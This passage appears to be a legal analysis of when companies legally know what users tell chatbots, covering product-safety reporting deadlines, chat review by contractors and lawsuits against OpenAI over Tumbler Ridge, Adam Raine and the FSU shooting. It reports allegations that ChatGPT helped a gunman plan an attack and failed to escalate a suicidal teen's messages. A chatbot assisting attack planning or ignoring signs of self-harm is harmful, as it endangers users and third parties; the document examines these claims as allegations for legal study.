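Regulators have fined companies whose staff were slow to pass on warnings internally. The Dutch regulator fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a 2018 breach 22 days late. It counted from January 13, 2019, when a hotel warned Booking.com, rather than from early February, by which time the security team had investigated. Ireland's regulator fined Twitter €450,000 in 2020 after staff failed to bring in the data protection officer promptly. It decided that Twitter should have been aware of the breach several days before the officer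 was.

People received the early warnings in both cases, so neither decision covers a report that only a machine had handled. The reasoning should still apply, because the companies lost over internal procedures that delayed the information. In practice, "aware" in Article 33 seems to mean something closer to "should have been aware" than the text suggests. A company that invites customers to report problems to an assistant would have trouble blaming the assistant for a delay.

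### Can a company say that nobody reads the chats?

A company defending a privacy lawsuit wants to show that few people see its users' conversations. If someone later sues over a danger reported in a chat, the same company may want credit for monitoring. Both claims can be true if software does the monitoring, but the company has to be careful about what it claims.

The journalist Joseph Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported in September that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Reviewers don't see usernames, but Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that they can see a summary of the user's memories, which sometimes indicates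 what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. Anthropic also has people review conversations from users who have switched on a setting that allows it.

Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action that month. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that OpenAI misled users about privacy because outside companies review millions of conversations without consent. The main dispute will likely be over what OpenAI told its users. Constantin reports that when 404 Media, Cox's publication, asked OpenAI where it had disclosed the review, OpenAI didn't answer until after the article came out, when it pointed to a help page.

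If the allegations are true, they would also weaken any general claim that nobody at OpenAI could know what users say. But they wouldn't show that OpenAI knew about a particular conversation. Suppose contractors read 10 million conversations a year, and ChatGPT's 900 million users each have one conversation a week. The contractors would then read about one in every 4,700 conversations.

Even if a contractor did read a conversation, OpenAI might not gain useful knowledge from it. Suppose the eleven-year-old's chat appears on a contractor's screen. The contractor's job is to rate the reply, so her age may not be material to that job in the sense that imputation requires. Without a username, the contractor also can't tell anyone which account is hers. OpenAI might be able to trace the conversation to the account, and a court would want to know whether it could and whether contractors had any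 way to ask it to do so.

The two kinds of rule treat anonymity differently, as European law shows. Constantin explains that the EU's highest court held in September 2025 that a company must tell people, when it collects their data, who will receive it, even if the recipient can't identify anyone. So hiding usernames wouldn't excuse OpenAI from telling European users about the reviewers, though it could be a good reason to doubt that OpenAI knew about a particular child through them.

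OpenAI has described a long-term plan that would separate human reading from automated monitoring more clearly. It wants to encrypt messages so that even OpenAI can't access them, and to build fully automated systems that detect safety problems. Only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a small team of human reviewers. A company with such a system could truthfully say that software checks every chat and people read very few.

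If a company tells a court that its software reliably detects children or threats, a plaintiff can use that statement to argue that the company should have known about the child or threat in the plaintiff's case. If it wins a privacy case by persuading a judge that it can't tell what users write, the doctrine of judicial estoppel may stop it from claiming the opposite in a later case. And if it advertises monitoring that it doesn't do, the FTC can treat the advertisement as deceptive, whatever the company knew about any individual chat.

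## When do product-safety duties begin if customers report a danger to a chatbot?

Most product-safety duties begin when a seller should have known about a danger, so a company usually can't postpone them by leaving its chats unread. Some deadlines for reporting problems with medical devices and drugs depend on when a staff member learns of the problem. An unread chat might not start those deadlines, but the regulators that set them also require companies to have a way of finding customers' reports of problems.

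A seller that learns of a danger may have to warn customers, report to a regulator or recall the product. The duty to recall depends less directly on what the seller knows. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a court can hold a seller liable for failing to recall a product, or for handling a recall badly, only if the government ordered the recall or the seller began it voluntarily.

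### Warning customers

Under section 2(c) of that Restatement, a product is defective if a reasonable warning could have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product isn't reasonably safe without it. In most US states, a seller has to warn only of risks it knew or should have known about. Until 1998, Massachusetts instead presumed that manufacturers knew every risk, even one that nobody could have discovered at the time. Its highest court abandoned this rule in *Vassallo v. Baxter*, a case about silicone breast implants, because liability can't induce a company to warn of something it had no way of knowing. But a seller must still test its products reasonably, and courts treat it as knowing what those tests would have revealed.

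Suppose again that the customer reports the melted plug on November 3. The message can't show that the retailer should have warned this customer before selling the heater. It may help someone who buys the same model on December 1 argue that they should have been warned, because the retailer had four weeks to look into the report.

The message may also help someone who bought the heater in October. Section 10 of the Restatement covers warnings after a sale, and *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway*, a 2012 decision by the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, sets out its four conditions. The seller must know, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk. It must be able to identify people who probably don't know about the risk. It must also be able to reach them with a warning they can act on, and the risk must be great enough to justify the burden of warning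 them. An online retailer usually has an email address for everyone who bought the heater, so the last three conditions should be fairly easy to meet for a plug that could start a fire, and the dispute would be about what the retailer should have known.

Roderick Jenks was seriously injured in 2006 when he fell off the back of a golf car made by Textron. Three years earlier, a lawyer for the family of someone who had died in a similar fall had asked Textron in a letter to put a warning on the back of its cars. Textron's assistant general counsel asked for more details but apparently didn't pass the information on within the company. The judge predicted that New Hampshire would recognize a duty to warn after sale and let Jenks's side present its evidence. The letter is stronger evidence than an unread chat because a Textron lawyer dealt with it, but Textron did not benefit from that lawyer's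 apparent failure to pass the warning on.

States differ on what kind of knowledge counts. In New Jersey, the duty to warn after a sale exists "irrespective of when the knowledge is or could have been acquired", according to Riker Danzig's *After The Sale*, so constructive knowledge is enough. Texas generally protects a seller that didn't make the product, with several exceptions. One applies if the seller actually knew of the defect when it supplied the product, so under that exception a retailer would be better off if nobody had read the chat.

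### How many complaints does it take?

Injured customers often use earlier complaints to prove what a company knew. In *Vassallo*, the jury saw other people's complaints about the implants, sorted by year and type of problem. The judge told the jurors to treat them only as evidence of what the manufacturer "was being told and was learning about its product", not as proof that the complaints were true. An unread chat clearly shows what the retailer was being told, but it may not show that the retailer was learning anything.

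The number of complaints matters more when a claim requires actual knowledge. In the Ninth Circuit's *Williams v. Yamaha Motor Corp.* (2017), boat owners accused Yamaha of fraudulently hiding a defect that made outboard motors corrode early. They alleged that individual supervisors had each handled 40 or 50 complaints, and that Yamaha had set up a customer service department of about two dozen people to handle the complaints. The court held that these allegations were enough to plead that Yamaha knew about the corrosion before it sold them the motors. Yamaha still won, because the owners hadn't plausibly alleged that the early corrosion was an unreasonable safety hazard.

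The court contrasted this with an earlier lawsuit against Hewlett-Packard that relied on 14 complaints, 12 of them undated, with no evidence that the company had received them. Chat transcripts are dated and stored in the company's own systems, so they avoid both problems. But the boat owners also described how complaints reached Yamaha's managers through a database. A retailer whose chats never reach a manager could argue that its case is different. That would be a decent argument against a fraud claim, but a poor one if the claim is that the retailer should have known about the danger.

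The earlier complaints also have to concern a similar defect, though not necessarily the same product. Jessica Beaty was driving her 2013 Ford Escape when its sunroof shattered for no apparent reason. In *Jacob Beaty v. Ford Motor Company* (2021), an unpublished decision, the Ninth Circuit let her use complaints about sunroofs on other Ford models because her expert had testified that they had the same defective design. A court would therefore probably count complaints about a different heater with the same plug against the retailer. By Ford's calculation, only 0.05% of the sunroofs had failed, but the court thought a jury could still find that buyers would want to know about the defect. At that rate, a retailer that had sold 40,000 heaters would have 20 melted plugs.

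### Reporting to the US product-safety regulator

Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must report certain dangers immediately to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). The duty begins when a company obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. According to CPSC's *Duty To Report Questions*, the company must report even if the product hasn't hurt anyone.

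In 16 CFR Part 1115, its interpretation of this duty, the Commission attributes knowledge to a company in two ways. First, a company obtains information when the information reaches an official or employee who can reasonably be expected to appreciate its significance (CPSC, 2019). Second, the Commission treats the company as knowing what a reasonable person in its position would know, including what it would have learned by taking due care to check whether complaints were true.

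The first route probably doesn't cover a message that only a chatbot received. A current model may well be "capable of appreciating the significance" of a melted plug, but it isn't an official or employee. The Commission doesn't need to read those words broadly, because the second route covers a company that takes complaints through a chatbot and never looks at them. The Act also supports the Commission on this point, since it allows civil penalties for "knowing" violations and defines the term to include knowledge that a reasonable person would have had after taking due care. Congress left this kind of constructive knowledge out of the pension deadline in *Sulyma*.

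Due care probably includes reviewing what customers tell a company's chatbot. Justia's *Injury and Accident Law* recommends that any firm selling consumer products have a system for reviewing and keeping complaints and inquiries. The law firm Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026) also advises companies to monitor online reviews, social media and consumer forums, as well as direct complaints and warranty claims. A retailer that should be monitoring consumer forums would struggle to justify ignoring messages customers sent to its own support assistant.

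### The clock after the first chat

Part 1115 sets three periods, and weekends and holidays don't count toward any of them. Information should normally take no more than five days to reach the chief executive or the person responsible for reporting. If it isn't clear whether the company has to report, it can investigate, normally for no more than 10 days. It must report within 24 hours of having information that reasonably supports concluding there is a reportable danger, even if the investigation isn't finished.

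Here are the latest dates for the heater if the retailer uses all three periods in full, which is the reading most generous to it:

| Step | A support worker takes the complaint on Tuesday, November 3, 2026 | The chatbot takes it, and an employee reads it the next day |
|---|---|---|
| The complaint reaches the person responsible for reporting | November 10 | November 12 |
| The investigation ends | November 25 | November 27 |
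| The retailer reports to the CPSC | November 27 | November 30 |

The dates skip Veterans Day and Thanksgiving. Having an employee check flagged chats each morning costs the retailer only one working day.

If no employee reads the chat, the Commission would have to estimate when a careful retailer would have found it. A careful retailer would probably have found a message as plain as "the plug melted" within a few days, so the deadline would still fall in early December.

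One melted plug doesn't necessarily mean the retailer has to report. A loose or worn wall socket can also melt a plug, so the retailer has a good reason to investigate first. It could inspect the returned heater, ask the manufacturer about other failures and search its own chats. At the end of the 10 days, the Commission treats the retailer as knowing everything a reasonably diligent investigation would have found. Searching the chats is an obvious part of that investigation, so the first complaint can make the retailer responsible for knowing what they contain.

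A retailer in doubt can report fairly easily, either by phoning the Commission or by writing to the manufacturer about the danger and sending the Commission a copy. The manufacturer's full report is more demanding. It must include copies or a summary of any safety complaints and a chronological account that begins with the first information that led to the report. If the retailer had forwarded the November 3 chat, the manufacturer's account might have to begin with that chat.

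### The clock after the twentieth chat

At the rates assumed earlier, customers report a melted plug on this model about once every 20 days. If the complaints are evenly spaced, the third comes on December 13, 2026, and the twentieth on November 18, 2027.

If an employee happens to open the twentieth chat, a quick search would find the other 19. The retailer would then very probably have reportable information and 24 hours to report it, not another 16 working days. The report would also already be late. If the Commission decided that a careful retailer would have recognized a defect by the third complaint, the report would have been due in early January even if the retailer used every period in full. That is more than 10 months before the twentieth complaint.

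A federal court considered a similar number of complaints in *United States v. Mirama Enterprises* (2004). The company reported the problem only after about two dozen customers had told it that its juicers had shattered, in some cases throwing out pieces of plastic and metal. It had to pay a $300,000 penalty. The maximum penalty is now much higher, at $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series of violations.

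The retailer's refund records could also count against it. In March 2026, the bicycle parts maker Shimano agreed to pay $11.5 million for failing to report cranksets that could separate while someone was riding. According to *The Importance of Timely Product Safety Reporting* (Henry, O'Donnell and Gopal, 2026), Shimano had received thousands of warranty claims between 2013 and 2022, as well as dozens of complaints about serious injuries, and had changed the cranksets' design or manufacture nine times. Many people who make a warranty claim only want a replacement, much as the heater customer only wanted a refund. But Shimano's employees evidently knew about the problem, since they kept changing the part. The settlement therefore doesn't show how the Commission would treat a company whose employees hadn't read any of the claims or complaints.

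According to LexBlog's *Second Up to Bat at ICPHSO and Swinging Hard* (2026), the Commission plans to review every recall for late reporting, including those under its fast-track program, which used to attract less scrutiny.

### Medical devices and drugs

The rules for medical devices depend more on what employees know. Under 21 CFR Part 803, a manufacturer has 30 calendar days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a death, a serious injury or certain malfunctions, or five working days if the danger to the public requires urgent action. The 30 days run from when the manufacturer "receives or otherwise becomes aware of" the information. For the 30-day report, the regulation treats a manufacturer as aware once any employee acquires the information, so the period can begin when a receptionist hears that an insulin pump failed.

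If a patient instead tells the pump maker's chatbot about the failure, the clock hasn't started under a literal reading of the definition, because a chatbot isn't an employee. The FDA could reply that the manufacturer "received" the information when the message arrived, but the word "otherwise" suggests that receiving information is just one way of becoming aware of it, so the definition would still apply.

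Part 803 separately requires manufacturers to have written procedures for identifying, in a timely and effective way, events they may have to report. A manufacturer whose chatbot receives reports of such events and passes none of them on doesn't have effective procedures, whether or not it missed a deadline.

US drug companies have a weaker argument that their duty begins only when an employee learns of the danger. Under 21 CFR 314.80, they must report a serious and unexpected side effect within 15 calendar days of "initial receipt of the information by the applicant", meaning the company that holds the drug's approval. That wording doesn't mention employees, and the regulation also requires the company to promptly review side-effect information from any source.

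In the EU, the deadline for reporting a drug's suspected side effects runs from "day zero". The European Medicines Agency's guideline defines this as the day when any of the company's personnel, including contractors, becomes aware of the minimum information: an identifiable patient, an identifiable person reporting, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. This resembles the device rule, but under the guideline, companies should also screen websites and other digital media they control, often enough to meet the deadline counting from the day someone posted the information. A company therefore can't delay day zero indefinitely by not looking at its own site.

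The table below compares the deadlines for a message that a customer sends on March 1 and an employee first reads on April 20.

| Report | What starts the clock | When is it due? |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous consumer product (US) | A suitable employee has the information, or would have had it with due care | Probably in late March |
| Serious injury from a medical device (US) | An employee becomes aware | May 20, on the literal reading |
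| Serious and unexpected drug side effect (US) | The company receives the information | Probably March 16 |
| Serious drug side effect (EU) | Personnel become aware, but the company must screen its own digital media in time | Probably March 16 |

The EU guideline predates modern chatbots, but its examples of digital media include websites, social networks and chat rooms. A private message to the drug company's own assistant is more clearly addressed to the company than a post in a chat room. Regulators don't seem to have settled the point explicitly. A working group convened by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences published recommendations on AI in drug safety in December 2025, according to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's podcast *Drug Safety Matters*. Much of the discussion in this field is about using AI to process reports that companies already have, which is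 a different problem.

A chatbot may not collect all four minimum facts. Someone who types "your tablets put my dad in hospital" has identified a patient, a drug company and roughly what happened, but perhaps not which tablets or who is writing. An employee on the phone would ask a couple of questions and get the missing facts. If the chatbot only expresses sympathy, the company may never have a complete report.

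A patient who tells a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT about the same side effect hasn't told the drug company. The chatbot's operator doesn't hold the drug's approval, so these reporting duties don't apply to it.

### What changes in the EU

Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, a manufacturer must immediately take corrective measures and inform consumers and the authorities if it has reason to believe, from the information *in its possession*, that a product it sold is dangerous. A stored transcript is in the manufacturer's possession even if no one has read it. The regulation also requires manufacturers to give consumers a way to submit complaints and to investigate the ones they receive, so a manufacturer would have a weak argument that it can't have "reason to believe" something from a message it hasn't seen.

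The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, governs compensation for damage caused by defective products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. As under the 1985 directive it replaces, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer knew about the defect or was careless. Unless the country has excluded this defense, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time. Whether the manufacturer had read its chats with customers is therefore irrelevant to the defense.

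The chats matter more as evidence. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. This is a large change in countries such as Germany, where claimants traditionally had little access to a company's internal documents. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to rebut that presumption.

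Suppose a heater catches fire and burns a customer in Munich, who asks the manufacturer for every chat that mentions the heater's plug. If the manufacturer has the chats but refuses to hand them over, it would face the presumption that the heater was defective. If it deleted them months before the fire under an ordinary retention policy, it has nothing to disclose, and the presumption wouldn't obviously apply. The customer might not need that presumption, because the court must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use, and a plug that melts in normal use looks like an obvious malfunction.

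The retailer is less exposed to these claims than the manufacturer. It is liable if it imported the heater into the EU. Otherwise, as a distributor, it is generally liable only if no responsible business based in the EU can be identified and it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

### When the chatbot is the product

The discussion so far has been about customers telling a chatbot that some other product is dangerous. People have also sued over harm from chatbots themselves. In those cases, the conversation is a record of how the product behaved and may also be a warning about it.

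The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. US law is less settled, and the leading decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She also sued Google, which had links to the company and its founders. Her claims included defective design and failure to warn. The defendants argued that the app was a service and that its output was protected speech.

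In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case continue. She held that the app was a product for Garcia's claims about defects in it, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, rather than about ideas or expression in the conversations. She wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish whether the app was defective or what the company knew about any defects.

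In January 2026 the parties in *Garcia* told the court that they had agreed to settle, without disclosing the terms, so no court will now decide those questions in that case. The decision supports treating a chatbot as a product, but it comes from a single trial judge at an early stage of the case, and other judges don't have to follow it.

If other courts follow it, the usual rules on warnings would apply to a company that has an unusually complete record of its product in use. A heater manufacturer hears only from customers who complain, but a chatbot company can hold the exact words its product produced each time it failed, including failures the user never noticed. If a defect appears in one conversation in 100,000 and users have 900 million conversations a week, there would be 9,000 examples a week. A jury could conclude that the company should have found the pattern, whether or not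 an employee had read any particular example.

The conditions for a duty to warn after sale would also be easier to meet, because the company can reach every user through the product itself and can often fix the problem for all of them with one update. Under the EU directive, a software manufacturer can't avoid liability by arguing that a defect appeared only after release if its failure to supply a safety update within its control caused the defect.

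The CPSC reporting rule may not apply to a chatbot, since the Act covers an "article" that companies make or distribute for consumers, and software alone might not qualify. A talking toy with a chatbot inside clearly would qualify. If a child told the toy that its battery was burning her hand, the toy's maker would have the same problem as the heater retailer, except that the product itself would have received the complaint.

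## When a user tells a chatbot about planned violence or suicide, does the company know?

If a company's employees read the messages, the company knows what the user wrote, but it may not know whether the user means it. If only software processed them, a court probably wouldn't find actual knowledge, and the dispute would be about what the company should have known. Even a company that knows may have no duty to act, because US law generally doesn't require people to warn strangers about someone else's violent plans. A family suing over a failure to warn therefore has to establish a duty as well as knowledge.

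### Three sets of lawsuits against OpenAI

The user's messages allegedly got furthest inside the company in the Tumbler Ridge cases. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. A lawsuit filed in April accused OpenAI of negligence for not reporting her after it flagged her ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that later plaintiffs allege OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled recommendations to alert the police. The province of British Columbia has also sued, alleging that employees flagged the conversations as dangerous and that OpenAI's leadership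 rejected an internal recommendation to notify police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins in Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports 37 claims in total.

OpenAI denies the claims about its executives but admits it banned the account in June 2025, about eight months before the shooting. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) reports that the company discussed telling the authorities but decided the conversations didn't meet its threshold, which required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company hadn't alerted police (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

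OpenAI would therefore struggle to argue that nobody there knew about the messages, but it can still argue about what they meant. A reviewer can know exactly what a user wrote and misjudge whether the user will act on it. If some employees thought this user was dangerous and their managers disagreed, OpenAI had the facts and may have made a bad decision, which is a question of negligence more than of knowledge. She also kept using ChatGPT after the ban, and what employees read in June doesn't show that anyone read her later conversations.

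The second case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family's case relies heavily on what OpenAI's software allegedly recorded. According to the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, the software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The family alleges that the flags increased from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, and that ChatGPT's memory recorded Adam's age. But the last image he uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk.

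The scores measure the classifier's confidence that a message belonged in the self-harm category, not how likely Adam was to hurt himself. A school essay about suicide could score highly. The increase in flags over time is stronger evidence. Suppose a user sends 300 messages a week about other subjects and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, or about three. If the errors were independent, the chance of 20 or more in one week would be far below one in a million. Real errors aren't independent, since a novelist writing about suicide might set off the classifier every day. Still, an employee who saw Adam's weekly counts would have had a very good reason to read his conversations.

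The 0% score shows the opposite problem, that a classifier judging one image at a time can miss what a person who had followed the conversation would understand immediately. The family alleges that OpenAI could also analyze whole conversations, and that doing this for Adam's "would have revealed textbook warning signs". This allegation concerns what OpenAI should have known. It is unclear whether OpenAI's systems produced all of the scores while Adam was alive, as the family alleges, or some come from a later analysis with the same software. Later scores would show what OpenAI could have detected, but not what it had on record.

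OpenAI replied that Adam misused ChatGPT, had a history of mental health problems and ignored several suggestions to seek help, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. These arguments mainly concern who or what caused his death. The last one also implies that the model responded to the danger, but a model's response doesn't by itself show that any person knew about it.

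In a similar case, *Gavalas v. Google*, a father alleges that Google flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content and never restricted it before the son killed himself. Lior thinks the number of flags could help justify a duty to protect such users.

The third set of cases arose from the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Joshi, whose husband died in the attack, alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it, didn't escalate the conversations to a person, and "failed to connect the dots". Reese Gourley, a survivor, sued OpenAI in August 2026 (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

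OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss Joshi's case. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting. The first argument is strong under an actual knowledge standard if no employee saw the conversations. Joshi's phrase about connecting the dots refers instead to a failure to draw a conclusion from information the system already had. How much this helps her depends on how obvious that conclusion was before the shooting, when the gunman's questions were mixed in with everyone else's.

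| Case | How far the messages allegedly got | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge | Employees read them and recommended telling police | Admits that it banned the account and didn't alert police; denies the claims about its executives |
| Raine | A classifier flagged them hundreds of times | Blames misuse and earlier mental health problems, and points to ChatGPT's suggestions to seek help |
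| Joshi | The model processed them and did not escalate | Could not have known the plan and had no duty to warn |

The middle column contains allegations, and apparently no court had made a finding about what OpenAI knew in any of these cases by early December 2026.

### Why knowledge doesn't create a duty

The best-known case on warning potential victims is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital, told his therapist that he was going to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist asked the campus police to detain him. They found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. Her parents sued the therapists and the police.

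Under the traditional rule, a person has no duty to control someone else's behavior, or to warn the people it endangers, unless they have a special relationship with the dangerous individual or the victim. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist has such a relationship with a patient. If the therapist determines, or under the standards of the profession should determine, that the patient poses a serious danger of violence, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

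The court held that the police had no duty to warn Tarasoff because they had no special relationship with her or Poddar, even though the therapist had told them that Poddar was dangerous. Only the therapist's side had a duty, although the police had much the same information.

The same court treated suicide similarly in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). The church's pastors had counseled a young man and knew he had attempted suicide. After he killed himself, his parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The court held that counselors who aren't therapists had no such duty.

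Most states have adopted some version of *Tarasoff*. Lior counts 29 that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit it and four that do neither. California later narrowed its rule by statute, so that a therapist generally isn't liable for damages unless a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. In *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004), a state appeals court held that the therapist must also have believed the threat. A California therapist who carelessly fails to recognize a danger is therefore usually safe from this kind of claim. It would be odd for a court there to require more of a chatbot company, at least if its only fault was failing to warn.

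### Is a chatbot company like a therapist?

OpenAI's argument that it doesn't have a therapist's duty has some support in cases about websites. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a man died after using a social website to find a drug dealer. A federal appeals court held that the site's operator had no special relationship with its users. A chatbot company also has no professional training in predicting violence, and even therapists aren't very good at it.

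But the website in *Dyroff* mostly passed messages between people, whereas ChatGPT has private conversations with its users, stores some of what they write and responds to their problems. OpenAI can also close an account or contact the police. Lior adds that confidentiality is a weaker objection than it is for therapists, because general-purpose chatbots will probably face less stringent confidentiality rules. A company that already lets contractors read conversations would struggle to argue that reporting a credible death threat is an intolerable breach of privacy.

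Scale is a more serious objection. Suppose that 90 of ChatGPT's 900 million users, or one in 10 million, are planning an attack. A classifier that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.01% of everyone else would flag 81 real planners and about 90,000 other people. If human reviewers then cleared 99% of the innocent users and none of the planners, the company would still report about 11 innocent people to the police for each planner, and armed officers could confront someone who had only been working on a short story.

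The victim may also be hard to identify. Poddar named one woman, but a person who fantasizes about a mass shooting may name no one. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a boy in custody had threatened to kill some young child in his neighborhood. The county released him, and he killed one. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn the neighborhood, partly because he hadn't threatened any identifiable person. *Thompson* weakens the Tumbler Ridge families' analogy to *Tarasoff*, but it doesn't fully answer their claim that OpenAI should have called the police, because telling the police is easier than warning a neighborhood.

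The plaintiffs don't need to show a special relationship if the defendant's own conduct made the danger worse, because the ordinary duty to take reasonable care then applies. This is why it matters whether ChatGPT encouraged or helped a user, as Joshi and Adam's family allege. It matters less that OpenAI isn't a therapist if the complaint is about what its own chatbot told someone, particularly if a court treats the chatbot as a product. Knowledge is still relevant, because a company has to be careful only about foreseeable harm, but it is much easier to foresee that some users will be suicidal than to know that a particular user is.

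Florida law may be a further problem for Joshi, because a state appeals court refused in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991) to follow *Tarasoff* even for psychiatrists. The legislature has since required mental health professionals to report certain specific threats to the police, but a chatbot company isn't a mental health professional.

Canadian law may end up governing the Tumbler Ridge cases. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada described three situations in which courts have required defendants to act to protect others. The defendant had invited people into a danger it created or controlled, supervised someone vulnerable, or exercised a public function or run a business that carries responsibilities to the public. The third situation might fit a company with hundreds of millions of users better than the American comparison with a therapist does. However, the court's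 usual example is a bar that serves a drunk driver, and a bar profits from the drinking that causes the danger.

Lior worries that a broad duty could lead companies to stop monitoring, since a company that doesn't review conversations may never know what users said. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, for example, the families have strong evidence of knowledge only because OpenAI reviewed the account. Lior expects courts to reject willful blindness as a defense here because the risk of serious harm is so clear. That is plausible for a company that switches off a working monitoring system after a warning. If a company never built one, an ordinary negligence claim would be a better way to challenge the lack of monitoring, provided the company has a duty at all.

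### When does a company aid an attack?

A plaintiff might instead argue that a company aided and abetted the attacker. In the leading recent case, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal antiterrorism statute. They argued that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms and did too little to remove it.

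The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies. To aid and abet a wrong, a defendant must consciously and culpably participate in it, so as to help make it succeed. The companies had treated ISIS like their other billion-plus users, and the family hadn't shown a significant connection between the companies' services and this attack. Failing to stop a wrongdoer isn't enough unless a separate duty requires the defendant to act. The Court also weighed knowledge and assistance together, so a plaintiff who can show only slight assistance needs stronger evidence that the defendant knew about the wrong and meant to help.

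A chatbot that writes individual answers for someone planning an attack arguably provides more assistance than a site that hosts a group's videos, but the company must also assist knowingly. In *Joshi*, apparently no employee was aware of the plan. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, employees did know about the messages, but OpenAI banned the account, which is nearly the opposite of assisting. If leadership overruled a recommendation to call the police, that would be a failure to act, so the plaintiffs would need another legal basis for a duty to act.

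In *Taamneh*, the Court interpreted one federal statute, but it relied on general common-law principles that other courts are likely to follow. The decision doesn't prevent a negligence claim, which requires neither conscious participation nor actual knowledge.

### What judges have decided so far

On December 3, 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in Northern California, ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations. According to The Canadian Press, OpenAI and Altman had not given specific, compelling reasons for keeping them secret. Corley called a blanket request "particularly inappropriate" because the media had already reported many of the conversations. She set the release for December 8 but excluded conversations about weapons and explosives, and told the parties to propose a narrow way to keep those sealed.

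OpenAI had also relied on the Stored Communications Act, a federal statute that restricts when certain providers can disclose their users' communications. Corley found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Whether it applies could matter beyond sealing, since a company might argue that privacy law prevented it from warning anyone. That argument would be weak even if the Act did apply, because the Act allows, but doesn't require, a provider to tell the authorities what it has if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury.

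The order is about public access to court records and doesn't decide what OpenAI knew or whether it was negligent. But the conversations may help people judge OpenAI's explanation that it saw no immediate risk in June 2025. Corley also wrote that a central issue in the cases is how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues", so by her account the cases concern the chatbot's conduct as well as the fact that OpenAI didn't call the police.

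In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge cases. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports its argument that courts in British Columbia are better placed to hear them, since the witnesses and records are there and the cases involve the province's police, schools and mental health services. If OpenAI wins on that ground, the families could sue again in Canada, and the California court would never decide what OpenAI knew. Corley apparently hadn't ruled on these motions by December 5.

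It is unclear whether the Florida judge had ruled on the motion to dismiss *Joshi* by then. OpenAI also argued that the First Amendment protects it, and Joshi responded that free speech can't shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A free speech defense fits her claim about ChatGPT's answers much better than her claim that nobody escalated the conversations. In a related case about a man who killed his mother and himself, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss or pause the lawsuit because of a parallel case in state court, and the court refused, Courthouse News reported. That ruling was about which court should proceed, so it doesn't help establish what OpenAI knew either.

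### Lawsuits by state attorneys general

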